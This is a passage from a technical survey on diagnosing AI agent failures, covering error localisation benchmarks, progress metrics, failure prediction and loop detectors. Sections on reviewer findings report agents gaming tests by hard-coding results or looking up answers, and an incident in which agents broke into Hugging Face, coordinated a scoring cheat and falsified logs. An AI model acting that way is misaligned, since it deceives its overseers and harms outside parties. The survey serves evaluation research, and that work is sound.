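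A taxonomy also depends on the systems it came from. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each keep a private context, and finds that three MAST types (step repetition, lost history and conversation resets) have no counterpart there because they presuppose a shared process. MAST also has no category for some of the other failures in those systems. The refund shop could start with MAST, but it would still have to read its own runs.

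### What reviewers found behind the scores

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. They then searched the logs with Docent, a tool that uses language models to find transcripts matching a written description. Most of their statistics come from 1,634 transcripts on three benchmarks: AssistantBench (web research), SciCode (scientific programming) and CORE-Bench (reproducing published research).

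Some of the successes were undeserved. In eight AssistantBench cases, the agent found the benchmark's answer online instead of working it out. On the other two benchmarks, some agents hard-coded plausible results to pass the tests.

Other scores were too low for reasons outside the agent's control. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. AssistantBench also includes an instruction not to guess, and some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, then withheld answers even when they had found the right information.

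Agents with equal scores could also behave very differently. An agent scores zero whether it declines to answer or leaks the user's credit card details while failing the task. Kapoor and colleagues found agents booking flights with the wrong card, which a customer would mind far more than a refusal.

Kapoor and colleagues' most expensive discovery was that an agent in τ-bench's official code had real benchmark tasks among the worked examples in its prompt. They noticed this only after they had paid for the runs, and dropped the agent from their results.

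They read a sample of the logs that Docent had flagged. This tests the tool's precision but not its recall, so the eight looked-up answers are best treated as a minimum. Some of the correlations are also hard to interpret. Agents that checked their own results were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark, but this could be partly because agents reach the checking stage more often on easy tasks.

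METR, an independent evaluator, did a different kind of review in August 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why, according to the opening of their report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. They focused on one week of activity.

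*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, had been communicating through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every task in the test, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it.

Before the review, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* relayed OpenAI's account that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. The investigators concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a secondary account. The two explanations call for different remedies, and the agents' scores could not have shown which was correct.

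The agents also tried to tamper with logs, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were falsified. Reviewers normally treat a trajectory as a true record. When agents can write to their own logs, reviewers need a second record that the agents can't alter, such as the payment provider's in the refund case.

### First, decisive and inherited errors

After a run fails, a developer wants to find the step that went wrong. Researchers call this task error localisation or failure attribution. "The step that went wrong" can mean several things, as a longer version of the faulty refund shows.

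| Step | What the agent does | Role in the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verifies the customer | None |
| 2 | Looks up the order under a mistyped number and finds nothing | First error |
| 3 | Looks it up under the right number | Corrects step 2 |
| 4 | Reads the policy | None |
| 5 | Checks eligibility, and the tool returns "yes" with a 15% fee | None |
| 6 | Tells the customer that there is no fee and that $120 will arrive | Decisive error |
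| 7 | Refunds $120 | Inherited error |
| 8 | Reports that it handled the return under the policy | Inherited error |

The mistyped number was the first error, but it did no damage. The decisive error is the one that makes the run fail, and inherited errors are later steps that go wrong because of it.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error with a counterfactual test. Take a failed run τ, and write Z(τ) = 1 for failure and Z(τ) = 0 for success. Replace the action at step t with a correct one, leave the earlier steps alone, and call the resulting run τ⁽ᵗ⁾. The error at step t is decisive if

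Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

If several steps pass this test, the earliest one is the decisive error. In the refund run, correcting step 2 changes nothing that matters. Correcting step 6 probably leads to a refund of $102. Correcting step 7 also produces the right final state, although the customer has already been promised more than that. Both steps 6 and 7 pass, so step 6 is the decisive error.

In their definition, Zhang and colleagues say that the actions after step t are adjusted "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, that would also remove all the later mistakes, so correcting even the mistyped number would make the run succeed. For the test to work, the later steps must change only as a result of the correction.

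### Who&When

Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When dataset around this definition. It contains 184 labelled failures from 127 multi-agent systems, most of which were generated by an algorithm and one of which was designed by hand. Three experts read each other's labels and discussed disagreements until they agreed. They spent about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial labels.

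The researchers had GPT-4o read the logs in three ways: all at once, one step at a time until it found a mistake, or by repeatedly splitting the log and choosing the half it judged to contain the error. It identified the responsible agent most accurately when it read the whole log at once, with 53.5% accuracy. It identified the decisive step most accurately when it read one step at a time, but its accuracy was only 14.2%, compared with about 11.6% for random guessing averaged the same way. On the longest logs, which had around 100 steps, its accuracy in identifying the step was close to zero with all three methods.

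In aggregate, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures on the hand-designed system, even though many of the individual verdicts were wrong. A developer with limited time could therefore learn which agent to work on first.

Locating errors in long runs remained difficult in 2026, even for models newer than GPT-4o. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) tested models on 1,000 runs by agents that research a question across many sources. GPT-5.4, working inside the coding agent Claude Code, found the first error in 17.5% of the runs. It succeeded on 24% of the easier runs and 7% of the harder ones. Who&When used different runs and a different target, so comparing the two sets of figures doesn't measure progress since 2025.

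### TRAIL

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can locate more than one erroneous step per run. Reviewers marked 841 errors in 148 traces of research and coding agents and assigned each error to one of 21 categories. A model must identify both the span and the category of an error. The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) judged each span separately and added a few checks on the whole run. Compared with having GPT-5.4 read a whole trace at once, using the same model in this system raised the share of flags that were right about both span and category from 14.6% to 61.6% on the research traces and from 1.4% to 63.8% on the coding traces.

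One research trace shows why the system needs to check both individual spans and the whole run. The agent had to find two figures in a YouTube video and ended up inventing them. Both kinds of check caught the invented figures, but only the span checks caught a malformed tool call, and only the whole-run checks caught the poor search and the agent's failure to adapt after repeated errors.

Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software. Their accuracy figures measure precision, so an evaluator could score well by flagging only the obvious errors. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) defines accuracy on TRAIL as recall, which rewards flagging a lot. Scores from the two papers can't be compared.

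Sanayei and colleagues built an agentic judge, Sauron, that must cite a source for every claim it makes about a run. A separate check compares each claim with its cited source. For example, if a claim lists a tool's output as $200 and the record shows $250, the check rejects the claim. On TRAIL, Sauron flags only spans cited in claims that passed, and it beat the benchmark's own judge and another agentic judge, Gandalf.

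### AgentProcessBench

In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had experts label all 8,509 agent steps in 1,000 runs on tasks from four benchmarks, including τ²-bench. A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. After an error, every step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated.

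In the refund run, steps 6, 7 and 8 would all get −1. The mistyped number in step 2 would probably also get −1, and the correction in step 3 would get +1. The first error in *AgentProcessBench* would then be step 2, whereas the correct answer in Who&When would be step 6. The same answer could therefore be right on one benchmark and wrong on the other.

Harmless errors like the one in step 2 are common enough that a developer who always repaired the first error would spend some time on them unnecessarily. In successful τ²-bench runs, the experts labelled 8% of the steps as incorrect.

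Two experts labelled each run and agreed on 89.1% of the steps (kappa 0.77). The experts could see labels suggested by three models, which might have influenced them. Fan and colleagues therefore asked other experts to relabel 100 runs without the suggestions, and the new labels matched the originals on 84.1% of the steps. The researchers conclude that the suggestions caused little bias, though the suggestions may explain some of the five-point difference in agreement.

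The best of 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with extended reasoning, labelled 81.6% of the steps correctly. In 65.8% of the runs, it correctly identified the first error or, if there was no error, flagged nothing. Models tended to approve too many steps. They had the most trouble with neutral steps, because it is often unclear whether a search was useful until the agent uses the result.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) improved small models' accuracy at locating the first error in agent trajectories by up to 5.4 points by training them only to judge whether the final result was right. The gains were smaller than on mathematics problems. The paper argues that a wrong proof usually contains an invalid line, while an agent may fail because of something it never did. The refund run that skipped the eligibility check contains no faulty eligibility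 step, so a reviewer has to mark the premature payment as the error.

### Counsel

A judge can flag the right step for the wrong reason, which would mislead a developer trying to fix it. Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, therefore had people review the judges' explanations as well. Their dataset covers 225 runs from τ-bench's retail tasks and from DA-Code, a data-science benchmark, with 1,131 labelled flags. Reviewers labelled each flag "spot on", right step but poor reasoning, or "should not have flagged". Three reviewers labelled the same 15 runs and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78. (Alpha is similar to kappa but can handle more than two reviewers.)

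| Judge | Flags | Right step | Right step and reason | Number fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning | 430 | 84% | 58% | 250 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning | 453 | 59% | 35% | 157 |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 87% | 60% | 148 |

The percentages in the table come from adding up the published counts. Pisupati and colleagues give slightly higher figures for their strongest judge, about 88% for the step and 65% for the reasoning. Qwen3 was slightly more precise than GPT-OSS with high reasoning, but GPT-OSS found 102 more errors that reviewers fully confirmed. Reviewers didn't look for errors that every judge had missed, so both models' recall is unknown.

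At each step, the judge sees only the conversation so far, the available tools and the agent's latest action. It doesn't see what happened next or its own earlier verdicts. Pisupati and colleagues limited the judge this way because a judge that has to stop a bad action on a live system must decide before the action takes effect. The limit also guards against hindsight bias. If the payment provider rejected a valid refund, a judge that knew about the rejection might blame the agent for attempting it.

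However, the judge sometimes flags errors too soon. In one DA-Code run, it flagged a reasonable intermediate step as an error, and the human reviewers, who could see the whole run, marked the flag as wrong. A judge with this view also can't tell whether an error is decisive, because that depends on what the agent does next. At step 2 of the refund run, it could detect the mistyped number but not that the agent was about to correct it.

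### Accuracy compared with guessing

Errors cluster at certain points in a run, so an evaluator can score well by always guessing the same step. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a set of runs by agents doing scientific research, 68.1% of first errors occurred at the first step. An evaluator could therefore reach 68.1% accuracy on these runs without reading them, by always choosing the first step.

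In customer service, errors tend to come later. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that in one set of airline runs, the decisive step came on average 84% of the way through. On Who&When it came nearer the middle. The paper also finds that always choosing the first step or always choosing the last, whichever suits the benchmark, is a strong baseline on every benchmark it examined. Operators testing an evaluator should therefore compare it with the best fixed guess for their own runs, because random guessing is too easy to beat.

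### Whether a failure has one decisive step

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has several right explanations, not the single one assumed so far, because experts can reasonably explain it in different ways. The paper attributes much of the models' poor record to benchmarks that accept only one answer, and reports that modern models do well when several are allowed.

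People agree more on some runs than on others. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), reviewers marked the critical error in 486 failed runs. Their kappa was 0.91 on 400 τ²-bench runs, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 on 86 coding runs, which averaged 120 steps. The objection therefore seems weak for short customer-service runs and stronger for long technical ones. But multiple answers can't explain all of the models' errors, since even 0.67 is far more agreement than the 2025 results on Who&When would suggest.

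Some apparent disagreements are only about numbering. *AgentAtlas* (2026) found that models were much more accurate when answers one step away from the label also counted as correct. The paper suggests that some models pick the observation that reveals an error, while the label marks the decision that caused it. A clear convention about which step to mark would fix this. Real disagreements need a different format, and *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) labels a set of contributing steps instead of one. For the refund, that set could include both the false promise and the payment.

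**Correcting the step and rerunning the agent** tests more directly whether that step caused the failure. A tester restores the environment to its condition just before the suspected step, replaces the step with a correct one, and lets the agent continue. The tester repeats this several times, and also runs the agent several times from the same point without the correction. If the refund agent succeeds in nine of ten runs with step 6 corrected and in six of ten when it chooses step 6 afresh, the original failure was partly due to chance.

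The tester needs to write the correction carefully, because mentioning the $102 figure in step 6 would give the agent a calculation that it might otherwise have got wrong later. The test also needs a restorable environment, including a simulated customer who responds to the new message, so it is rarely possible for a run on a live system.

A tester can also put an error into a successful run and see whether the run then fails. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a dataset of 12,326 failures made this way. The cause of each failure is known because the tester put it there, but *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports cues in the dataset that help a model guess the cause without diagnosing the failure.

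Even if the shop can reliably locate the decisive error, it still has to choose what to repair. It could change the agent's instructions so that the agent quotes the fee correctly at step 6, or it could make the payment tool at step 7 reject any amount above the order total minus the fee. The second repair leaves the decisive error in place, so a customer might still hear a wrong figure, but it would also stop overpayments caused by other mistakes.

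## Measuring progress toward the goal

After a developer repairs an agent, it may still fail the same task but get much further, and a pass or fail score doesn't show the improvement. Suppose a task has ten subgoals, which are intermediate conditions that an evaluator can check separately, and each depends on the one before. A final-state check fails both an agent that gets stuck on the first subgoal and an agent that gets stuck on the ninth. If nearly every run of a task fails, the developer learns almost nothing from these scores about which version of the agent is better.

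### AgentBoard's progress rate

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, introduced the progress rate to measure partial success. They split a goal into K subgoals and compare every state the agent reaches with each of them:

r_t = max over i ≤ t of (1/K) × Σ f(s_i, g_k)

Here s_i is the state after step i, g_k is the k-th subgoal, and f is 1 if the state meets the subgoal and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all K subgoals, and the maximum keeps the best result so far. For tasks where a state can be more or less similar to the goal, such as filling in a spreadsheet, f instead measures the state's similarity to the whole goal and can take any value from 0 to 1.

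One household task, putting a clean egg in the microwave, has four subgoals: opening the fridge, taking the egg, cleaning it in the sink and putting it in the microwave. An agent that cleans the egg but never gets to the microwave scores 0.75.

Four of the paper's authors rated 60 runs on each of eight tasks as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% complete, without seeing the automatic scores. The correlation between their ratings and those scores was above 0.95 on every task. The raters had helped design the metric and probably judged progress by similar criteria, so people from outside the project might agree with its scores less.

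The progress rate can separate agents that almost always fail. Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b completed only 2.1% and 3.9% of the tasks, but their progress rates were 18.9% and 24.6%. Sometimes, though, the success rate separates agents better. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, GPT-4 and Lemur-70b had similar progress rates (76.5% and 71.8%) but very different success rates (39.0% and 11.6%). Both agents apparently found it easy to get most of the way through a task, and they differed mainly in whether they finished.

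### Labelling every step in OSWorld-Pro

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the progress of agents that operate a Linux desktop through clicks and keystrokes. The benchmark has 305 tasks with 2,814 subgoals, or about nine per task. One task is to create a spreadsheet of quarterly finances, a report that summarises it and a presentation that includes its chart. A language model drafted the subgoals and people corrected them. The researchers left out tasks whose later subgoals didn't depend on the earlier ones.

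Annotators then went through recorded runs and answered four questions about each step:

1. **Target.** Which subgoal is the agent working on, if any?
2. **Feasibility.** Is it possible to complete that subgoal in this environment?
3. **Progress.** Did the step visibly advance the subgoal?
4. **Completion.** Did the step complete the subgoal for the first time?

If a subgoal requires a menu option that doesn't exist, the answer to the second question is "no", so the answers to the third and fourth must also be "no". If the subgoal is to add a slide to a presentation, clicking the "New Slide" button counts as progress, and also as completion if the slide appears in the right place. Closing a leftover menu afterwards still targets the subgoal but counts as neither progress nor completion.

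The benchmark has 67,264 of these labels, four for each of about 16,800 steps, and they took more than 5,000 hours of work. A reviewer labelled each run before seeing the annotator's answers. The two agreed closely on all four questions, with a kappa of 0.99 for target, 0.85 for feasibility, 0.87 for progress and 0.94 for completion.

### How judges compare with people

Wang and colleagues also had language models answer the four questions. Each judge received a whole run in one request, with a screenshot for every step, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could handle requests of that size. The scores below are macro-F1 percentages, the average of the F1 for "yes" answers and the F1 for "no" answers. A judge that always gave the same answer would score at most 50.

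| Question | Human reviewers | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 98.4 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
| Feasibility | 91.6 | 61.9 | 58.9 |
| Progress | 94.1 | 74.7 | 52.8 |
| Completion | 97.6 | 94.3 | 93.3 |

Both models used their highest reasoning effort. Sol, the best judge overall, came close to the human reviewers on completion but was almost 20 points behind on progress and 30 behind on feasibility.

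Wang and colleagues suspect progress and feasibility are more subjective. A subgoal may look impossible until the agent opens the right submenu. If an agent adds a required function to a program but also introduces a bug, a judge could reasonably say that it made progress or that it didn't. But the human reviewers faced the same ambiguities and scored above 90 on both questions, so subjectivity can't explain most of the gap.

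The judge, Sol, was too optimistic about feasibility. People marked the target as infeasible 15.3% of the time, but Sol did so only 5.1% of the time. Extra reasoning made this worse, since Sol marked the target as infeasible 9.7% of the time with reasoning turned off.

The judge's instructions may be another cause. The annotators had detailed rules, for example that checking earlier work usually doesn't count as progress. The prompt that Wang and colleagues publish for the judge contains no such rule, just the question of whether the subgoal is "being progressed towards". The judge and the annotators may have been answering slightly different questions, and adding the annotators' rules to the prompt would be an easy way to test this.

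Judging all the runs with Sol cost $249.60, or about 82 cents per task, whereas an annotator needed 5 to 20 hours per task. Luna cost $15.45 in total, or about 5 cents per task. It was nearly as good as Sol at judging completion, but on progress it was barely better than always giving the same answer. A developer who only wants to count completed subgoals can therefore use the cheaper judge, but even Sol is unreliable at judging whether an individual step helped.

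### What subgoals show about agents

Wang and colleagues then tested 14 agents, with Sol as the judge. The last three columns of the table show the average number of steps an agent spent per subgoal for subgoals it completed, feasible subgoals it failed, and infeasible subgoals.

| Agent | Tasks fully completed | Feasible subgoals completed | Steps, completed | Steps, failed | Steps, infeasible |
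|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% | 6.7 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4% | 89.2% | 9.9 | 28.7 | 39.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% | 7.2 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% | 4.9 | 8.2 | 17.8 |
| Minimax M3 | 28.9% | 52.5% | 21.2 | 64.3 | 80.7 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost the same share of tasks, but Opus 5 missed about twice as many subgoals. If all tasks had the same number of feasible subgoals, Opus 5 would have missed about 59% of the subgoals in the tasks it failed, and Sol about 27%. Sol apparently came much closer to completing the tasks it failed, a difference that a pass rate couldn't have shown.

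However, Sol was also judging itself. Wang and colleagues find it reassuring that Sol ranked four Claude models above itself on completed tasks. But the three GPT-5.6 agents ranked highest on completed subgoals, so some bias remains possible.

The step counts show how agents behave when they are stuck. Sonnet 5 spent about 40 steps on an infeasible subgoal, four times as many as Opus 5. A user who pays for each step would prefer an agent that gives up sooner, as long as it doesn't also give up on feasible subgoals.

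Even a fully successful run can include a lot of wasted work. In one run, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but got stuck several times, once for 59 steps of actions that had nothing to do with the goal. Its average run on the benchmark took 76 steps. A search for exact repeats could miss such a stretch because irrelevant actions don't have to be identical.

### A progress score worked out by hand

Suppose the refund task has five equally weighted subgoals: verify the customer, find the order, confirm eligibility, refund $102 to the card, and tell the customer the amount and the fee. In this run, the agent makes a mistake just before reaching its step limit.

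| Step | What the agent does | Subgoals met now | Current progress | Highest so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verifies the customer | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | Looks up the order | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | Reads the policy | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | Confirms eligibility | 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | Refunds $102 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 6 | Cancels the refund by mistake | 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The AgentBoard formula gives this run 0.8, although the customer has received nothing. Even the current progress of 0.6 overstates the agent's success, because three of the five subgoals only involve looking things up. The shop could give the payment more weight, but reporting it separately would be clearer.

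When an agent undoes its own work, its score drops only if the evaluator uses current progress instead of the highest progress reached so far. *AgentQuest* (2024) defines a progress rate that can fall during a run on some benchmarks. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reruns a task's final-state checks after every turn and defines progress as the share that pass. In its example, a user asks an agent to move a wake-up alarm earlier and turn off all the others. One attempt only reads the list of alarms, so its progress stays at zero. Another moves the wake-up alarm and turns off the gym alarm but leaves the work alarm on, so it gets credit for two changes. If the agent then turned the gym alarm back on, it would lose some of that credit.

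*ProCredit* uses these changes in progress to train agents. With a small Qwen model, this raised task completion on AppWorld's standard test set to 71.5%, compared with 67.5% for the best method that rewarded only the final outcome. Adding the final progress score to the reward, without crediting the turns that produced it, didn't help. But the progress measure includes only checks that fail at the start of the task. If an agent deletes an alarm it should have left alone, its progress may not fall, because a check for that alarm would have passed at the start.

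**Valid shortcuts** can also lower a progress score. If the shop had made "read the policy" a subgoal, an agent that got the fee from the eligibility tool would lose credit, just as it does when compared with a reference trajectory. *AgentBoard* avoids this by editing about 5% of its problems so that each goal has only one sequence of subgoals, but a shop can't edit its customers' requests. *CirrusBench* (2026), a benchmark of cloud-service support, counts skipped subtasks as "logical jumps" and treats them as a sign of efficiency. That method would wrongly treat skipping a required step, such as the eligibility check, as efficient.

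*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether a run meets each subgoal. An agent can therefore get credit for reaching a subgoal by an unexpected route, but the judge can make mistakes. The paper also reports the highest progress over k attempts, which, like pass@k, measures an agent's best-case performance.

Exploration often looks like wasted effort when agents are scored on progress. Reading the policy in step 3 earns no credit, although the agent couldn't calculate the refund without it. *ProCredit* also gives no credit for queries, and OSWorld-Pro's annotators usually gave none for checking earlier work. Rewarding agents for progress alone might discourage them from looking up a payment before reporting it as done.

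### Estimating the chance of success after each step

Another way to score a step is to estimate how likely the agent is to succeed after taking it, which doesn't require a list of subgoals. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that on long tasks with many valid routes, it is unclear what makes a single step correct, and that only the eventual outcome matters as a label.

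Models that score individual steps are called process reward models. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, trained one to estimate two quantities:

promise = Q(s_t, a_t)

progress = Q(s_t, a_t) − Q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

Q is the expected outcome if the agent takes action a_t in state s_t and then continues as it normally would. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, Q is the chance of success. Suppose the refund agent has a 50% chance of success before it reads the policy and an 80% chance afterwards. Reading the policy scores +0.3, and cancelling the refund in step 6 would score well below zero. Xi and colleagues give the example of an agent that leaves a web page to log in before posting a comment, which brings it closer to its goal even though it moves away from the page it needs.

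One way to estimate Q is to restart the agent from the same state several times and see how often it succeeds, but this takes a lot of compute. Xi and colleagues instead update each step's estimate using the estimates for later steps and the final result.

The model was tested by using it to choose an agent's actions. At each step, the agent proposed several actions, and the search kept those the model scored highest. With a small Qwen model on WebShop and the widest search, the agent scored 76.0%. It scored 57.0% when a model trained only on final outcomes chose the actions, and 54.5% with a model trained only on promise. On BabyAI, a navigation game, the advantage over the promise-only model was less than one point. These results show that the estimates can help an agent choose between actions, but they don't show that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of success. Q also depends on the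 agent, since a strong agent may recover from a step that would cause a weaker agent to fail.

A run's outcome is hard to predict midway through. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, asked five models to state their confidence at each step of long research tasks. At the end of a run, confidence separated successes from failures with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither confidence nor any other signal they tested exceeded 0.60. One reason is that agents often abandon one line of search for another. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions, 87% of runs included at least one such switch. In one successful run, the agent's confidence fell from 70% to 55% before a new search led it to the right person.

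Failure predictors can also score well by recognising hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two coding tasks, each attempted ten times. The agent solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that knew these rates but never looked at a run would have an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, but would do no better than guessing within either task.

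They found the same pattern in about 80,000 recorded coding runs. After five turns, their predictor had an AUROC of 0.69 across all tasks but only 0.54 when they compared runs of the same task by the same model. After 20 turns, the AUROC for these same-task, same-model comparisons was 0.65. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimate that stopping runs early would be worthwhile only if the AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

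*Divergent Paths* (2026) reports more encouraging results for a predictor that can delay its prediction until its confidence is high. On τ²-bench, it stopped 45% of runs early, predicted their outcomes with 84% accuracy and saved 20% of all steps. But that accuracy is measured across many tasks, so some of it may come from recognising difficult ones. The predictor also stops runs it predicts will succeed. This saves money for a tester who only needs to know the outcome, but a customer requesting a refund still needs the agent to finish the task.

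### Prefix executability

*Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures how far an agent gets before it makes an invalid tool call. A prefix is the first k calls of a run. It is executable if every call in it uses an available tool with valid arguments, refers to things that exist, meets the tool's preconditions and is accepted by the environment. A script checks this without a judge or a reference trajectory.

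If a run has T calls and the first invalid one is call number F, the run's score is (F − 1)/T. A run without invalid calls scores 1. Rezaeian and colleagues also report the share of runs with no invalid calls, and how often agents succeed despite making an invalid call.

In one example, an agent has to remove a contact. It first uses the phone number as the contact's identifier, and the tool rejects the call without changing anything. The agent then searches for the number, finds the right identifier and removes the contact. Its score is (1 − 1)/3 = 0, although it completed the task. The agent that skipped the eligibility check and refunded $120 scores 1, because the tools accepted all of its calls. Prefix executability is therefore a poor measure of progress, and Rezaeian and colleagues themselves note that it doesn't guarantee that a run is semantically correct or safe.

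Measuring progress can show a developer how an agent reached its successes. On BFCL, a benchmark of multi-step tool use, one agent built on Llama 4 Maverick succeeded in 148 of 200 runs, but only 10 of those successful runs had no invalid calls. In another test on BFCL, an agent built on GPT-5.4 wrote a plan and then followed it. When a second model checked the plan before the agent followed it, the share of runs without invalid calls rose from 47% to 94%, while the success rate stayed at 94%. On the airline and retail tasks of τ³-bench, checking the plan brought no clear improvement.

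A count of failed tool calls would show some of the same differences, but not when the first failure happened or whether the agent recovered. Those details matter most when a rejected call has consequences, such as a bank blocking a customer's card after repeated failed charges. In the contact example, a rejected call changes nothing, so an early mistake does little more than add the steps needed to correct it.

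## Detecting loops and stalled runs

An agent can stall even when every call it makes is valid, for example by looking up the same order again and again. Exact repetition is the easiest kind of stall to detect because a script can find it without knowing the agent's goal.

### Defining a loop

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, give each step t a signature made of the tool call and its observation:

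x_t = (norm(a_t), o_t)

Here a_t is the call, o_t is the observation, and norm removes differences in whitespace and argument order. A step is a looping action if an earlier step in the same run has the same signature, which requires the two observations to be identical to the last character. A run loops if it contains at least one looping action, and the loop rate is the share of runs that loop. The detector takes a few lines:

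```
seen = empty set
for each step t:
    x = (norm(call_t), observation_t)
    if x is in seen:
        flag step t
    else:
        add x to seen
```

Suppose the refund agent makes these six calls:

| Step | Call | Observation | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | get_order(id=4417, fields=all) | $120, paid by card | No |
| 2 | check_eligibility(id=4417) | Eligible, 15% fee | No |
| 3 | get_order(fields=all, id=4417) | $120, paid by card | Yes |
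| 4 | refund(id=4417, amount=102) | Accepted | No |
| 5 | payment_status(id=4417) | Pending | No |
| 6 | payment_status(id=4417) | Cleared | No |

Step 3 is a true repeat of step 1, since only the order of the arguments differs. Step 6 makes the same call as step 5 but returns a different result, which gives the agent new information.

Small changes to the tools would cause detection errors. If the payment were still pending at step 6, the detector would flag the check, even though waiting is correct. If every order record included the time of the lookup, the observations in steps 1 and 3 would differ and the detector would miss the repeat. A team can prevent this by removing such fields before the comparison.

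In one case from CodeGym, a benchmark that turns coding problems into sequences of tool calls, an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times and got the same coordinates each time because it had never marked that server as visited.

### What different detectors miss

Agent software uses several other rules, which differ mainly in whether they look at the observation and how exact a match they need.

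| Detector | What it misses | What it may wrongly stop |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the number of steps | Any loop that ends before the limit | A long run that is still making progress |
| Same call several times within a window | Reworded calls, and repeats far apart | Repeated status checks, even if the answer changes |
| Same call and result four times | The first few repeats, and results that contain a timestamp | Waiting for a status that hasn't changed yet |
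| Cycle of two or more actions | Long or irregular cycles | Useful alternation, such as scrolling and clicking through a list |
| Similar text | The same failed idea in very different words | Short, stable answers |
| Judge | Stalls that look like work | Slow exploration |

Step limits are simple but act late. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes agents that kept trying to read a file that didn't exist, which the existing limits were too coarse to catch. The paper's coding agent, OpenDev, therefore computes a fingerprint of each call's tool name and arguments and looks for three identical fingerprints among the last 20 calls. The fingerprint leaves out the call's result, so an agent that repeats the same call to check on a build and sees "queued" and then "running" would trigger the rule on its third check, and OpenDev would skip the call that might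 have returned "finished".

OpenRouter's *doom loop detection* lets developers make exceptions for harmless repetition. They can set the detector to observe a tool without intervening, or change which inputs it uses to compare two calls.

According to its documentation, OpenHands' *agent stuck detector* checks the results of actions as well as the actions themselves. It flags an agent after four identical action-observation pairs, or after three errors from the same action. It also flags two pairs that keep alternating, three or more messages in a row without user input or progress, and repeated errors about context size. Four is a cautious threshold, which makes sense for a detector that can halt the run. But the comparison includes the thought the agent wrote with each action, so an agent that justifies the same command in new words each time might avoid detection.

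Desktop agents need looser matching, because two clicks on the same button rarely have the same coordinates. *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) treats nearby clicks as the same action and also looks for repeating patterns of two to four actions. These rules will flag an agent that is scrolling down a long page, so the agent's own model checks each flag against the current screenshot and recent actions. Its input doesn't include which rule fired. When Lee and Choi lowered the threshold from three repeats to two, one agent's success rate fell from 34.8% to 33.0%, close to the 32.8% it achieved with no loop control. The drop is small, given that results varied by about one point between runs, but it fits their explanation that the stricter rule interrupted legitimate repeats.

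An agent can also repeat a failed attempt in different words. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) represents stretches of three, five or eight steps as numbers and flags a loop when the numbers for three consecutive stretches are very close. *The Mirror Loop* (2025) proposes flagging text that barely changes in meaning or wording over three iterations. Its thresholds were provisional, and it warns of false alarms on tasks whose correct answers are short and stable.

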